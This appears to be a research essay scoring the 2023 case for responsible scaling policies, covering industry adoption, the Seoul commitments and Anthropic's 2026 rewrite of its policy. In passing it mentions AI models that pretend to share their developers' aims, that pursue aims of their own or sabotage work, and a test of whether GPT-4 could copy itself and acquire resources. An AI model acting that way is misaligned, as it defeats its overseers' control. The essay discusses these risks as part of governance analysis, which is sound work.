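# How the 2023 case for responsible scaling policies has fared

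## What the 2023 advocates predicted, and how to score it

A responsible scaling policy (RSP) is a document in which an AI developer states which capabilities it can handle safely with its present safeguards, and what it will do if a model exceeds those capabilities. The safeguards are measures against misuse, theft of the model and loss of human control over it. ARC Evals (now METR), a research group that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, promoted the idea in 2023. That September, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, became the first major developer to publish such a policy. Other companies use different names, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The general term for all of these policies is "frontier safety framework".

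In March 2023 *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, called on all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not stop quickly. The United States had no binding rules for such systems. In July the leading companies agreed only to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, and an executive order and legislation were still to come.

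RSPs were an attempt to get people on both sides of the pause debate to accept an agreement to stop if certain things happened. Between 26 September and 1 November 2023, METR and four individuals close to the idea wrote down what they thought would come of it. Some of their statements were forecasts, some were hopes, and some only sketched how things might go well.

### What a policy contains

In METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, the group listed five components of a good policy:

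- Limits: which observations about dangerous capabilities would indicate that further scaling is, or may well be, unsafe.
- Protections: which safeguards the developer needs in order to contain catastrophic risks.
- Evaluation: how the developer will catch early warning signs that a model is approaching a limit.
- Response: whether the developer is prepared to pause if a model passes a limit and safeguards cannot improve quickly, and to treat the dangerous model with enough caution in the meantime.
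- Accountability: how outsiders can verify that the developer keeps its commitments and can criticise them, and what prevents rushed or opaque changes to the policy.

Limits and protections together form an if-then commitment: if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place before continuing. The level of capability that triggers the requirement is now usually called a capability threshold.

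METR uses bioweapons as an example. Someone with enough expertise in biology could probably already build a dangerous pathogen, and a future language model might make that expertise widely available by walking a would-be terrorist through laboratory protocols. A developer would therefore commit to testing its models for this ability. If a model had it, the developer would have to ensure that nobody, inside or outside the company, could get the model to help with a bioweapon, and that malicious actors could not steal the weights (the trained model's numerical parameters), since a thief could run a copy without the developer's restrictions.

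If a developer could not prevent harmful use, it would have to refrain from deploying the model, even internally. If it could not protect the weights, it would have to secure them as well as it could and build no more models with such capabilities until its security was sufficient. With both safeguards in place, it could carry on, which METR thought desirable because the same knowledge would probably be useful in medical research. For much more dangerous capabilities, such as the potential to cause human extinction, METR thought adequate safeguards might require advances in basic science whose timing nobody could predict. In that case, an RSP might commit the developer to an indefinite pause.

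METR itself raised the obvious problem that careful developers might slow down while careless ones moved ahead. Its answer was an escape clause, which lets a developer set its commitments aside if competitors go ahead without similar ones. METR's version required the developer to believe that the risk from others' continued scaling was unacceptably high, and to have exhausted other ways of preventing it, including intensive advocacy for regulation. To continue without adequate safeguards, the developer then had to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its own scaling was no longer safe. It also had to be clear that the danger from AI systems, including its own, was immediate.

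### Forecasts, hopes and sketches

METR set out three steps it considered "realistic to hope" for. Within a few months, more than one developer would have adopted a reasonably strong initial RSP. Third parties would then compare and stress-test the policies, which would improve them, while the developers gained experience following them. Later, more than one developer would have strong, field-tested policies, and regulators could draw on them and hire the people who had carried them out.

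Only the prediction about adoption has a date. METR claimed that existing practice would help make regulation better targeted, more effective and more practical, but it did not predict that governments would legislate. It expected outsiders to seek higher standards than developers had set for themselves.

ARC Evals (now METR) changed the tone of *Responsible Scaling Policies* within a month of publishing it. The original version called RSPs "one of the most promising paths forward" for reducing the risk of catastrophe and a "pragmatic middle ground". METR edited the page on 26 October, after readers worried that people would see RSPs as a good substitute for regulation, or conditional pauses as a good substitute for an immediate global pause. It added a warning to the opening that voluntary commitments would not be enough and that it did not intend RSPs to replace regulation, then or later.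 It also weakened its claim that adopting an RSP "should be" a strong signal that a developer will notice when scaling becomes too dangerous and react. After the edit, adoption "should ideally be" a signal of how likely the developer is to do so. Both versions present RSPs as a testbed for later regulation, so the forecast about regulators did not change, but METR's critics in early October were reading a page without the opening disclaimer.

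On 14 October, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic research scientist who had helped draft the company's policy, described a much more ambitious path in *RSPs are pauses done right* (evhub, 2023). AI companies would commit to stop scaling at particular capability levels and resume only when they met targets for safety, alignment and security. Governments would see this system working and base hard regulation on it. Meanwhile, researchers would develop "understanding-based" tests, which a developer passes by showing that it understands a model's inner workings well enough to rule out, for example, that the model only pretends to share its developers' aims. Governments would make these tests compulsory for any model that might be capable of taking over. A company that could not pass would have to stop scaling and put its resources into understanding its models.

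The plan depends on distinguishing capability evaluations, which test whether a model could do something dangerous if it tried, from safety evaluations, which test whether it would try. Hubinger thought that developers could already do capability evaluations reliably, given fine-tuning and careful engineering, but that nobody yet knew how to do safety evaluations. David Krueger objected in the comments that new ways of drawing capabilities out of a model arrive unpredictably, and that a model built into a larger system can do things that tests of the model alone would miss. If Krueger was right, a model could pass a threshold without anybody noticing. Hubinger conceded that he had probably put his claim too strongly, but maintained that developers could manage the problem, for instance by restricting who could use their most capable models.

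Hubinger called this "one particular story of success" and said that he did not necessarily expect it to happen by default. He was very worried that it could fail at any step, so it would be unfair to score every step as a prediction. But he asserted some of the supporting claims outright, and those can be tested. He wrote that starting with voluntary commitments is historically one of the most effective ways to shape regulation, because governments are good at dealing with an industry when 80% of it has accepted a standard and the other 20% is pushing ahead without it. He also argued that companies would find it easier to accept limits on future models than on present ones, and reported "positive signals" from companies that had not yet published policies.

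Paul Christiano, whom METR credits with much of the intellectual content of RSPs, wrote on 24 October that he believed they already made effective regulation more likely, because they showed policymakers what companies were actually doing, gave them something to improve step by step, and made serious precautions seem legitimate. He also wrote that he would have significant reservations about RSPs if he thought they made regulation harder, which makes his support unusually easy to test in principle. He thought that a very good RSP, effectively implemented, might cut risk about tenfold. That figure is a personal judgement about an ideal policy, not about Anthropic's or any other that existed. The record cannot confirm or refute it, because no one can observe the risk of a catastrophe that has not happened.

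*We're Not Ready* (27 October 2023) makes the political argument most clearly. Its author, Holden Karnofsky, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, would have preferred a global pause backed by regulation, covering hardware and algorithms as well as training, but he did not think a large coalition for it existed. Some people thought the risks were far-fetched, some thought developers would solve the problems in time, and some cared more about keeping the United States ahead of other countries. He argued that all of them could agree to stop under certain conditions, and he expected this broader consensus to make well-designed, well-enforced regulation easier to get.

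Karnofsky also acknowledged that governments might regard RSPs as sufficient and decline to regulate, or copy them into law. He expected any industry-backed arrangement to become a minimum for regulation if there was strong political support for rules well beyond what companies wanted. Without that support, he thought conditional pauses in industry standards would still be a major benefit. He judged the risk relatively low and worth taking. He also disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

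On 1 November, Anthropic's chief executive made the case to governments in *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (Amodei, 2023). He explained that Anthropic's policy sorts models by AI Safety Level (ASL), and each level requires its own safeguards. Anthropic's models at the time were at ASL-2. ASL-3 would begin when a model became operationally useful for catastrophic misuse of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. Anthropic would then need security that non-state attackers could not defeat, and a deployed model that never gave out the dangerous information, even when world experts tested it. Amodei said this would take research breakthroughs. Anthropic also had to define ASL-4 rigorously by the time it reached ASL-3.

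Amodei called RSPs a prototype for regulation, not a substitute for it. He did not want governments to write Anthropic's policy into law word for word. He hoped that companies would refine the general idea and that governments would use the best elements of each version to build "well-crafted testing and auditing regimes with accountability and oversight". He wanted a "race to the top" in which companies and countries built on one another's ideas. He gave no dates or probabilities, so this is a stated hope, but he offered it as the head of a leading AI company to officials who were deciding whether to legislate.

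### Six predictions

The five texts overlap a good deal, and most of what they claim about the future reduces to six predictions.

1. Companies adopt RSPs. This is the firmest of the six, because METR gave both a number (more than one developer) and a date (a few months).

2. Comparison and criticism make the policies stronger. METR thought this realistic to hope for, and Amodei wanted companies to compete over it. Any test has to look at what developers commit to and carry out, since a longer document can contain weaker promises.

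3. Governments turn the policies into binding law. Hubinger sketched this, Amodei hoped for it, and Karnofsky expected company policy to become a legal minimum if political support was strong. METR claimed only that experience with RSPs would be useful to regulators.

4. Thresholds force developers to build safeguards, and make danger evident when it arrives. Christiano thought that Anthropic's policy already created urgency around safeguards, and that strong signs of dangerous capability would probably come before a catastrophe. The two halves can come apart: a developer may add safeguards as a precaution while its tests leave the actual danger unsettled.

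5. Developers pause when safeguards are missing. A pause here means a halt to training, internal use or release that the developer would otherwise have continued, made because it judges its safeguards insufficient. A delay for commercial reasons does not count. METR included willingness to pause among its five components, and Christiano thought that even preliminary policies raised the probability of a pause, although Karnofsky wrote in 2026 that a substantial voluntary pause had never been a core goal.

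6. Voluntary policies help stronger regulation and do not hinder it. Christiano stated this most directly. Critics feared the reverse, and simeon_c (2023), in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, wanted every RSP to carry a warning against using it as public policy.

### Rules for scoring

Each prediction should be scored on whether the thing happened and, separately, on whether RSPs caused it. A company might publish a policy because METR and Anthropic had shown how, because a government had asked it to, or because a customer insisted. Prediction 1 comes true in all three cases, but the advocates can claim credit only in the first. The best evidence of influence is specific, such as a law that borrows distinctive features of company policies, or an official's explanation that existing practice made a requirement possible. The order of events can rule out a cause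 but can't establish one. Companies' statements are also evidence, but weaker when the company benefits from the account it gives.

Prediction 6 is hard to score because it is purely a claim about causes. A strict law might have passed despite voluntary policies, and a weak one might have been the best available with or without them. Scoring the prediction means comparing what happened with what would probably have happened if no company had adopted an RSP. In the settings where Christiano had advocated RSPs, the most likely alternative seemed to him to be less action rather than more. Anyone who thinks the alternative was a moratorium will score the same events very differently.

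How firmly an author spoke also matters. Hubinger called his full chain of events, which ends with governments blocking companies until their models pass understanding-based tests, one possibility, so it should be read as a description of success and not scored as a failed prediction. Karnofsky's expectation about a legal minimum applies only where political support was strong. Most of the predictions have no deadline, so those where nothing has happened should be scored as still unfulfilled. They are worth less the longer that lasts while AI capabilities advance, because the purpose was to have safeguards and rules ready in time.

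METR's largest claim was that widespread adoption of "high-quality RSPs" with all five components would significantly reduce catastrophic risk. The quality condition is reasonable, but it lets advocates answer any disappointment by saying that the policies were not good ones. Poor quality therefore counts as evidence against prediction 2, which was that the policies would improve, and does not excuse failures on the other predictions.

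Prediction 3 needs a finer measure than yes or no, because "binding law" covers everything from a duty to post a document online to a licensing regime. Five levels of stringency are useful here:

1. Publish a policy. The law requires a developer to have one and make it public, and leaves the content to the developer.
2. Follow it. A developer that departs from its own published policy breaks the law.
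3. Meet minimum content. The law prescribes what the policy must cover or achieve, so a developer cannot comply by promising very little.
4. Submit to outside checks. Somebody independent of the developer tests the models or audits compliance.
5. Be stoppable by an authority. A public body can forbid or halt training, use or release when safeguards fall short.

The levels do not always come in order. A legislature could require an audit of a policy whose content it leaves entirely to the developer, and the auditor would then check compliance with whatever the company chose to write. Level 3 also has a weak form, in which developers must set a threshold for a danger such as bioweapons risk, and a much stronger one, in which the law specifies where to set it or which safeguards must follow.

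All five of the 2023 advocates had in mind more than a duty to publish a policy and follow it. Amodei's testing and auditing regimes are at level 4 on this scale. Hubinger's story needs level 5, and so does METR's long-term aim of rules that restrict AI systems when nothing else would contain the risk. One of Christiano's examples of government action, requiring new safeguards before a company trains a larger model than any that exists, would be hard to enforce without the power to stop a training run. Karnofsky was less specific, but a company policy cannot serve as a legal minimum unless the law fixes some of its content, which means at least level 3.

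## Whether other companies adopted similar policies

METR's first prediction was easy to meet because Anthropic had already published a policy, so only one more company had to do so within a few months. On 18 December, OpenAI (2023) released a beta version of its Preparedness Framework, which uses a model's risk level to determine whether the company may deploy it or develop it further. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

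When METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* first came out in August 2024, only three developers had yet made detailed public commitments of this kind. Nine more have done so since, and all nine signed an agreement that the British and South Korean governments announced in May 2024. The prediction's later success therefore depends heavily on what that agreement was and where it came from.

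### What companies promised at Seoul

The two governments announced the agreement on 21 May 2024 at the AI Seoul Summit, the successor to the British summit where Amodei had spoken six months earlier. Sixteen companies signed, nine of them American (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI). The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China. Four more joined later: Magic and Nvidia from the United States, and 01.AI and MiniMax from China. The UK government last added names to *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 7 February 2025, days before the next summit opened in Paris.

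That summit was the deadline. By then, under the UK government's published text, each company was to have a public safety framework focused on severe risks. The framework had to do several things:

- Set thresholds at which the severe risks from a model would be intolerable unless the company adequately reduced them, explain how the company chose those thresholds, and give specific examples.
- Explain how the company would keep risks below the thresholds, including how it would secure the weights of unreleased models.
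- Lay out what the company would do if a model reached a threshold. It could continue only if it judged that the remaining risk would stay below the limit. "In the extreme", companies undertook "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk down.

This is an if-then commitment, and on paper it is stricter than METR's own proposal, because it has no escape clause.

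The companies kept a lot of discretion. Each one chooses its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and judges whether its models have reached them. A company can define the thresholds not only by capabilities but also by estimated risk, the safeguards in place or how it will deploy the model, as long as it is possible to assess whether a model has breached them. Companies can also change their approach if they publish their reasons.

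The agreement has no enforcement mechanism either. It is explicitly voluntary, assigns nobody to check the frameworks, and sets no penalty for missing the deadline. Companies promised to be open about how they carried it out, but they could withhold information if sharing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit.

The British government had some reason to doubt that this would be enough. At the previous summit, four major developers had agreed to open their systems to testing before release. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, Politico reported in late April 2024 that three of them had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute pre-release access. Computer Weekly asked the responsible ministry whether voluntary commitments were sufficient and when it would push for mandatory ones. The ministry replied that the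 Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

### Who kept the promise

The best record of compliance is METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of the policies companies have published. By mid-March 2025, about a month after the Paris summit, it had eleven entries, including a draft from xAI. So at most ten of the twenty signatories met the deadline with a finished policy, and three of those ten had written theirs before they signed.

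| Date | New frameworks | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | 1 |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | 2 |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | 3 |
| By mid-March 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver | 10 |
| By December 2025 | Nvidia, xAI (final version) | 12 |

xAI and Nvidia were late. Six signatories had still published nothing in a later version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* that includes all twelve frameworks: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices without writing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR counts neither as compliance, which seems right, since the promise was specifically about severe risks from frontier models.

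The total has been stable since. In March 2026, Williams and Freund, two researchers at GovAI, which studies AI governance, counted eleven companies that had adopted such policies after Anthropic (*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). Including Anthropic, the total was still twelve. By then, governments in Europe and the United States had begun to require such documents, so a company publishing its first framework now is weak evidence of voluntary adoption.

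Twelve of the twenty companies, or 60%, have published frameworks, well short of Hubinger's 80% mark for an industry that is ready for regulation. But that share understates how much of the frontier the frameworks cover, because the twelve include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, while several of the companies that published nothing were never close to training the most capable models.

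A published framework can also leave out things the company promised at Seoul. The December 2025 edition of METR's survey, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, tabulates what the twelve policies contain. Nine have capability thresholds, nine have conditions for halting deployment, and eight have conditions for halting development. Only six have all three: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Amazon's and xAI's policies have no conditions for halting development, Magic's has none for halting deployment, and Cohere's has none of the three.

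This test is harsh because the Seoul commitments allowed companies to define thresholds without reference to capabilities, but lenient because METR recorded only whether an element was present, not how good it was. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed twelve developers' frameworks, found commitments so vague that it was hard to tell whether companies had kept them. In July 2026, grades for nine companies' frameworks in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) still ranged from B- to F.

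The largest gap is among Chinese companies and developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. None of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework. DeepSeek, probably the Chinese developer best known abroad, never signed at Seoul. China has its own AI Safety Commitments, and METR's list links to a Carnegie article on how closely they mirror the Seoul ones. But these are also promises rather than frameworks, and all twelve policies METR lists come from companies outside China.

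Of the six signatories that have not published a framework, all except Inflection have released model weights openly. A threshold set in advance would matter most for these five companies, because a developer cannot recall a model or add safeguards to it once other people have copies. Openness alone does not explain who published, though, since Meta and Nvidia also release open-weight models and both have frameworks.

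### Why companies published

In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) claimed some of the credit for other companies' policies. It said that one purpose of its own policy was to encourage them, and that this worked, with OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopting broadly similar frameworks "within a few months". That fits OpenAI, which took three months, but Google DeepMind took eight and published in the same month as the Seoul summit. Anthropic also benefits from this account, which it gave while announcing that it was dropping its commitment to pause.

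The obvious rival explanation for other companies' policies is a request from the British government. In September 2023, the same month Anthropic published its RSP, the UK's Technology Secretary asked leading AI companies to set out their safety policies before the November summit. The request covered nine areas, the first of which was "responsible capability scaling". As the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) describes it, this is essentially an RSP. The government did not require companies to have one, and offered the document as a guide to what good policy might look like.

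The UK government listed replies from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It had therefore asked both OpenAI and Google DeepMind about RSP-like policies within weeks of Anthropic's announcement, so the order of events doesn't show how much the request and the announcement each influenced them.

The most informative evidence is OpenAI's reply to the British government, dated 26 October 2023. In *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk*, OpenAI (2023) said it was already developing a Preparedness Framework, with capability evaluations, monitoring, a governance structure and a range of protective actions. It also described an older Deployment Safety Board, run jointly with Microsoft, which had to approve the release of any model above a certain capability level. The board had already reviewed GPT-4, which came out six months before Anthropic's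 policy. OpenAI noted that the board had some of the features often discussed in connection with RSPs, although the board did not decide whether to train a model.

OpenAI therefore had some relevant practice before Anthropic published anything, which is evidence against the idea that OpenAI simply copied a competitor. But the reply does not show that OpenAI had begun to write its framework before September. The framework seems to have been at an early stage in October, since OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness*, which announced the team responsible for it, called it by a different name, a "Risk-Informed Development Policy".

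OpenAI was also responding to the RSP idea. In its reply to the government, it explained that it had not called its document a Responsible Scaling Policy because better algorithms can sharply raise capabilities without much increase in scale. In December, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* acknowledged other organisations for publishing Responsible Scaling Policies and encouraged the rest of the industry to adopt similar approaches.

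Some of the influence may have come directly from METR rather than through Anthropic. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI gave the Alignment Research Center, which METR was then part of, early access to test whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources. The people who developed the RSP idea were already working with OpenAI months before anyone published a policy. This weakens Anthropic's particular claim but supports the advocates' broader one, since METR was the leading advocate.

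There is less evidence about Google DeepMind. It had answered the British request, and it published its policy in the same month that it signed the Seoul commitments, so the approaching summit is a plausible reason for the timing. Anthropic's example may well have mattered too, but the only direct evidence for that is Anthropic's own statement.

The Seoul agreement was probably the deciding factor for the companies that came later. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft all answered the British request in 2023, but none of them published a framework until after they had signed the Seoul agreement, which specified what a framework should contain and set a deadline. One review of the 2023 documents, *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, concluded that no company had shown anything close to a real policy on which models it was willing to train, and that only Anthropic had something approaching one for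 deployment. After Seoul, the British government followed up through UK AISI, whose *Conference on frontier AI safety frameworks* covered the commitments one by one, with sessions on who should set thresholds and how anyone could validate them.

The governments were asking for something that others had already developed, however. The British document draws on work by research institutes, companies and civil society groups. *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, the UK government press release that accompanied it, describes responsible capability scaling as something that several companies were "already putting into action". The document lists it separately from the six areas that many leading companies had committed to at the White House in July 2023, so the idea entered official policy between July and October. The government's request and Anthropic's policy came so close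 together that officials probably did not work from the finished policy. More likely, both came out of the same discussions, in which METR was prominent. The Seoul summit then brought the same structure of thresholds, safeguards and a refusal to proceed to companies that had shown little interest in it on their own.

Williams and Freund go further and write that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. This is an informed outside judgement, but they do not say which companies or which passages. Similarity between the frameworks cannot establish whether they are right, because companies that followed the Seoul text without reading Anthropic's policy would also have produced similar documents.

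Even if no company had published an RSP in 2023, OpenAI would probably have written some procedure for dangerous models, given its safety board and pressure from two governments. It is much less clear that the procedure would have tied safeguards to thresholds, or that Britain and South Korea would have had a working example to show sixteen companies.

Prediction 1 was correct about the outcome. A second developer had a policy within three months, and twelve had one by the end of 2025, although eight of the twenty companies that promised a framework at Seoul did not deliver one. The prediction was partly correct about the cause. The RSP idea very likely shaped what companies published, and Anthropic's example probably led OpenAI to publish sooner, but most later adopters published because governments had given them a deadline.

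## Whether the policies became stronger or weaker

Prediction 2 was that the policies would improve as outsiders compared them and embarrassed the companies with the weakest ones. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still defends this "race to the top." He writes that many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He adds that customers and the media sometimes have the same effect.

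This should work best for practices that outsiders can see and competitors can adopt without giving up much. It is less suited to a promise to stop work, because a company gives up nothing until the promise applies and might then lose its place in the market by keeping it.

### Three frameworks before 2026

Under its first policy, Anthropic had to test its models every three months and leave a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. In version 2.0, in October 2024, it lengthened the interval to six months and dropped the fixed margin because it did not think the science of testing could support one. It also stopped naming the tests in advance and instead required its staff to make a case that a model was far enough from each threshold.

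Anthropic itself disclosed at the same time that it had missed some of the original requirements. The failures were small. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic concluded that it needed to track compliance better, but also that its rules needed to be more flexible. In return for that flexibility, version 2.0 added new reports on each model's capabilities and safeguards, and a new threshold for models that could significantly speed up AI development.

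Two revisions in 2025 removed requirements that were about to apply. Amodei had told governments in 2023 that Anthropic would have to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Anthropic dropped that rule in March 2025 and put the ASL-3 safeguards into effect in May. It argued that thresholds do not come in neat groups, and promised to review all of them whenever it upgraded its safeguards. On 14 May it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic reasoned that the bioweapons danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak (a trick for getting round a model's restrictions) was more likely to lead to that than theft by an employee. That may well be right, but outsiders have little reason to rely on a company's next standard when it relaxes the current one in the month it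 has to meet it.

The escape clauses also became broader. Williams and Freund found that Anthropic's original clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. From version 2.0, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Google DeepMind's February 2025 revision made its adoption of the framework depend partly on whether other developers adopted similar measures.

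OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

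METR proposed an escape clause in 2023, so including one is consistent with the original idea. But METR attached a demanding condition, which was that the developer had to tell the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. Anthropic came closest to this by promising to acknowledge the risk from AI systems, including its own, and to press the US government for regulation. OpenAI's clause assumes that the risk would stay about the same. The dates are consistent with companies copying one another's clauses, but they don't prove it.

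| | Anthropic, September 2023 to July 2026 | OpenAI, December 2023 to April 2025 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision of thresholds | Fell: reasoned arguments replaced fixed tests and margins | Rose somewhat: two levels tied to a definition of severe harm, but persuasion dropped out | Rose somewhat: a recommended security level for each threshold, and more risks covered |
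| If safeguards are missing | At first a pause; now a delay only under certain competitive conditions | No release at the "High" level and no further development at "Critical" | At first a hold or extra precautions; later, release only after an internal body accepts the safety case |
| Outside checks | Grew, but compulsory only in narrow circumstances | At first a promised audit; later, outside testing when OpenAI thinks it is warranted | At the company's discretion |
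| Way out | An emergency, then a careless rival; since February 2026 Anthropic rarely needs one | None at first; a careless rival since April 2025 | Depends on other developers since February 2025 |

### What Anthropic changed in version 3.0

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 3.0 removed language that had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless Anthropic's safeguards kept the risk at an acceptable level.

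Anthropic now separates the measures it plans to take regardless of its competitors from those it recommends for the whole industry. The two differ widely at one threshold in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July. This threshold covers models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop a new biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a model make a strong argument that attackers are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. It expects this to require roughly Security Level 4 on the research organisation RAND's scale, which means protecting the model's weights from theft by states. Anthropic itself plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses and to share policy recommendations with governments.

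Williams and Freund point out that this reverses the starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with demanding future requirements and could lower them if competitors did not match them. Now it begins with modest ones and raises them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. Version 3.4 sets out the circumstances:

- Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will have one very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
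- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make such an argument. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.
- A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost. Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

"Highly capable" means that a model crosses the threshold for automating AI research, so none of the promised delays applies to a model that is dangerous only because it could help make weapons. The delays also don't cover the case that worried METR in 2023, in which several developers are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic thought a situation in which a unilateral pause would make the world less safe was likely enough to prepare for, though it did not say this had already happened. It therefore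 replaced its commitment without invoking the escape clause, which would have required it to identify a particular developer.

Version 3.0 also changed a threshold that Anthropic's models were approaching. Under the previous policy, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to explain how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing aims of its own. On 10 February, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that ruling it out was increasingly difficult. Two weeks later, the new policy dropped the threshold and left only a much higher one, for AI that doubles the pace of progress. Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which disclosed most of what the old rule was meant to bring out, but it gave up the obligation to make such disclosures at the old threshold.

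Anthropic replaced the pause commitment with two kinds of document. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic grades itself on these goals but does not treat them as hard commitments. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, explain how dangerous Anthropic's models are, which safeguards are in place and why Anthropic believes the benefits justify the remaining risk. The reports cover public models and some that only Anthropic's staff can use. If Anthropic's main justification for going ahead is that its own contribution to the danger is small, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of its directors, must approve the report.

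External review is required only if a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has redacted so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. Reviewers see a nearly complete version and publish their opinion, but they can't block a release.

None of this lowered the safeguards Anthropic already had in place. Williams and Freund at first reacted badly to the rewrite, but came to think that the reports and the Roadmap partly made up for the lost commitment. They noted that no other frontier company explained its decisions about internal models in such a structured way. But Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

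### The reasons for dropping the pause

Anthropic's main reason was that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. This argument was familiar in 2023, when METR used it to justify escape clauses. Anthropic now went further, concluding that a company should not make the commitment at all unless others are bound too.

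The second reason was that no company could meet the higher requirements alone. RAND has concluded that its Security Level 5, which is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable attackers, is not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have kept its old structure by defining the higher ASLs to be easy to meet. It rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy, which seems right, because a pause commitment with easy conditions would have looked stronger than the new policy without being stronger.

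Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic and led the work on version 3.0, also thought the old policy distorted the company's judgement. Declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold would have triggered very burdensome safeguards or a halt, so Anthropic had a strong incentive not to do it. He argued more generally that companies don't know enough about the future to choose binding commitments well. Uncertain test results made this worse, because Anthropic could neither rule out a danger nor prove it to anyone else.

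Williams and Freund accept much of this. They think admitting the constraint in advance was better than keeping the commitment and falling behind, or keeping it and using the escape clause when the time came, which would have tempted Anthropic to understate how much risk it was adding. But they also think that if Anthropic believes only collective action will work, it should have been pushing harder for regulation. They suggest some less demanding promises it could have made unconditionally, such as minimum spending on the Roadmap's goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability.

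They were more worried that other companies would have an excuse to drop their own pause commitments, without publishing anything in return, if the developer that invented the commitment called it unrealistic.

### Whether it was ever a commitment

Anthropic always had the right to revise its policy, so some critics concluded that it had never committed itself to anything. Others accused it of breaking a promise. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, collects the evidence for both views.

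When someone complained that Anthropic's original policy did not make clear when the company would pause, Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read it. He quoted Anthropic's commitment to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its ability to scale outstripped its ability to follow the safety procedures. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalls more than a dozen occasions on which Anthropic employees told him that the policy bound the company. Some said they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers, a kind of protection that Anthropic now only recommends.

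Hubinger later said that he had described the policy's limits and had not promised that they would never change. This is a fair reading of his words, but it doesn't fix his 2023 argument, because a company that can change a limit when it reaches it has not agreed to stop there. Anyone who accepted continued development because they thought a later pause was guaranteed did not have that guarantee.

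Habryka thinks that the old policy was unworkable, that Anthropic should never have published it, and that abandoning it was correct. He also thinks Anthropic should face consequences for breaking a promise that had benefited it, partly by helping it recruit people who would otherwise have hesitated to work there. According to thezvi, almost nobody argued that Anthropic should pause purely because it had said it would. The dispute was over how much to trust the next set of commitments. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, acknowledged that the company had misjudged the political environment of 2026, but argued that the new promises were still meaningful because outsiders could verify more of them.

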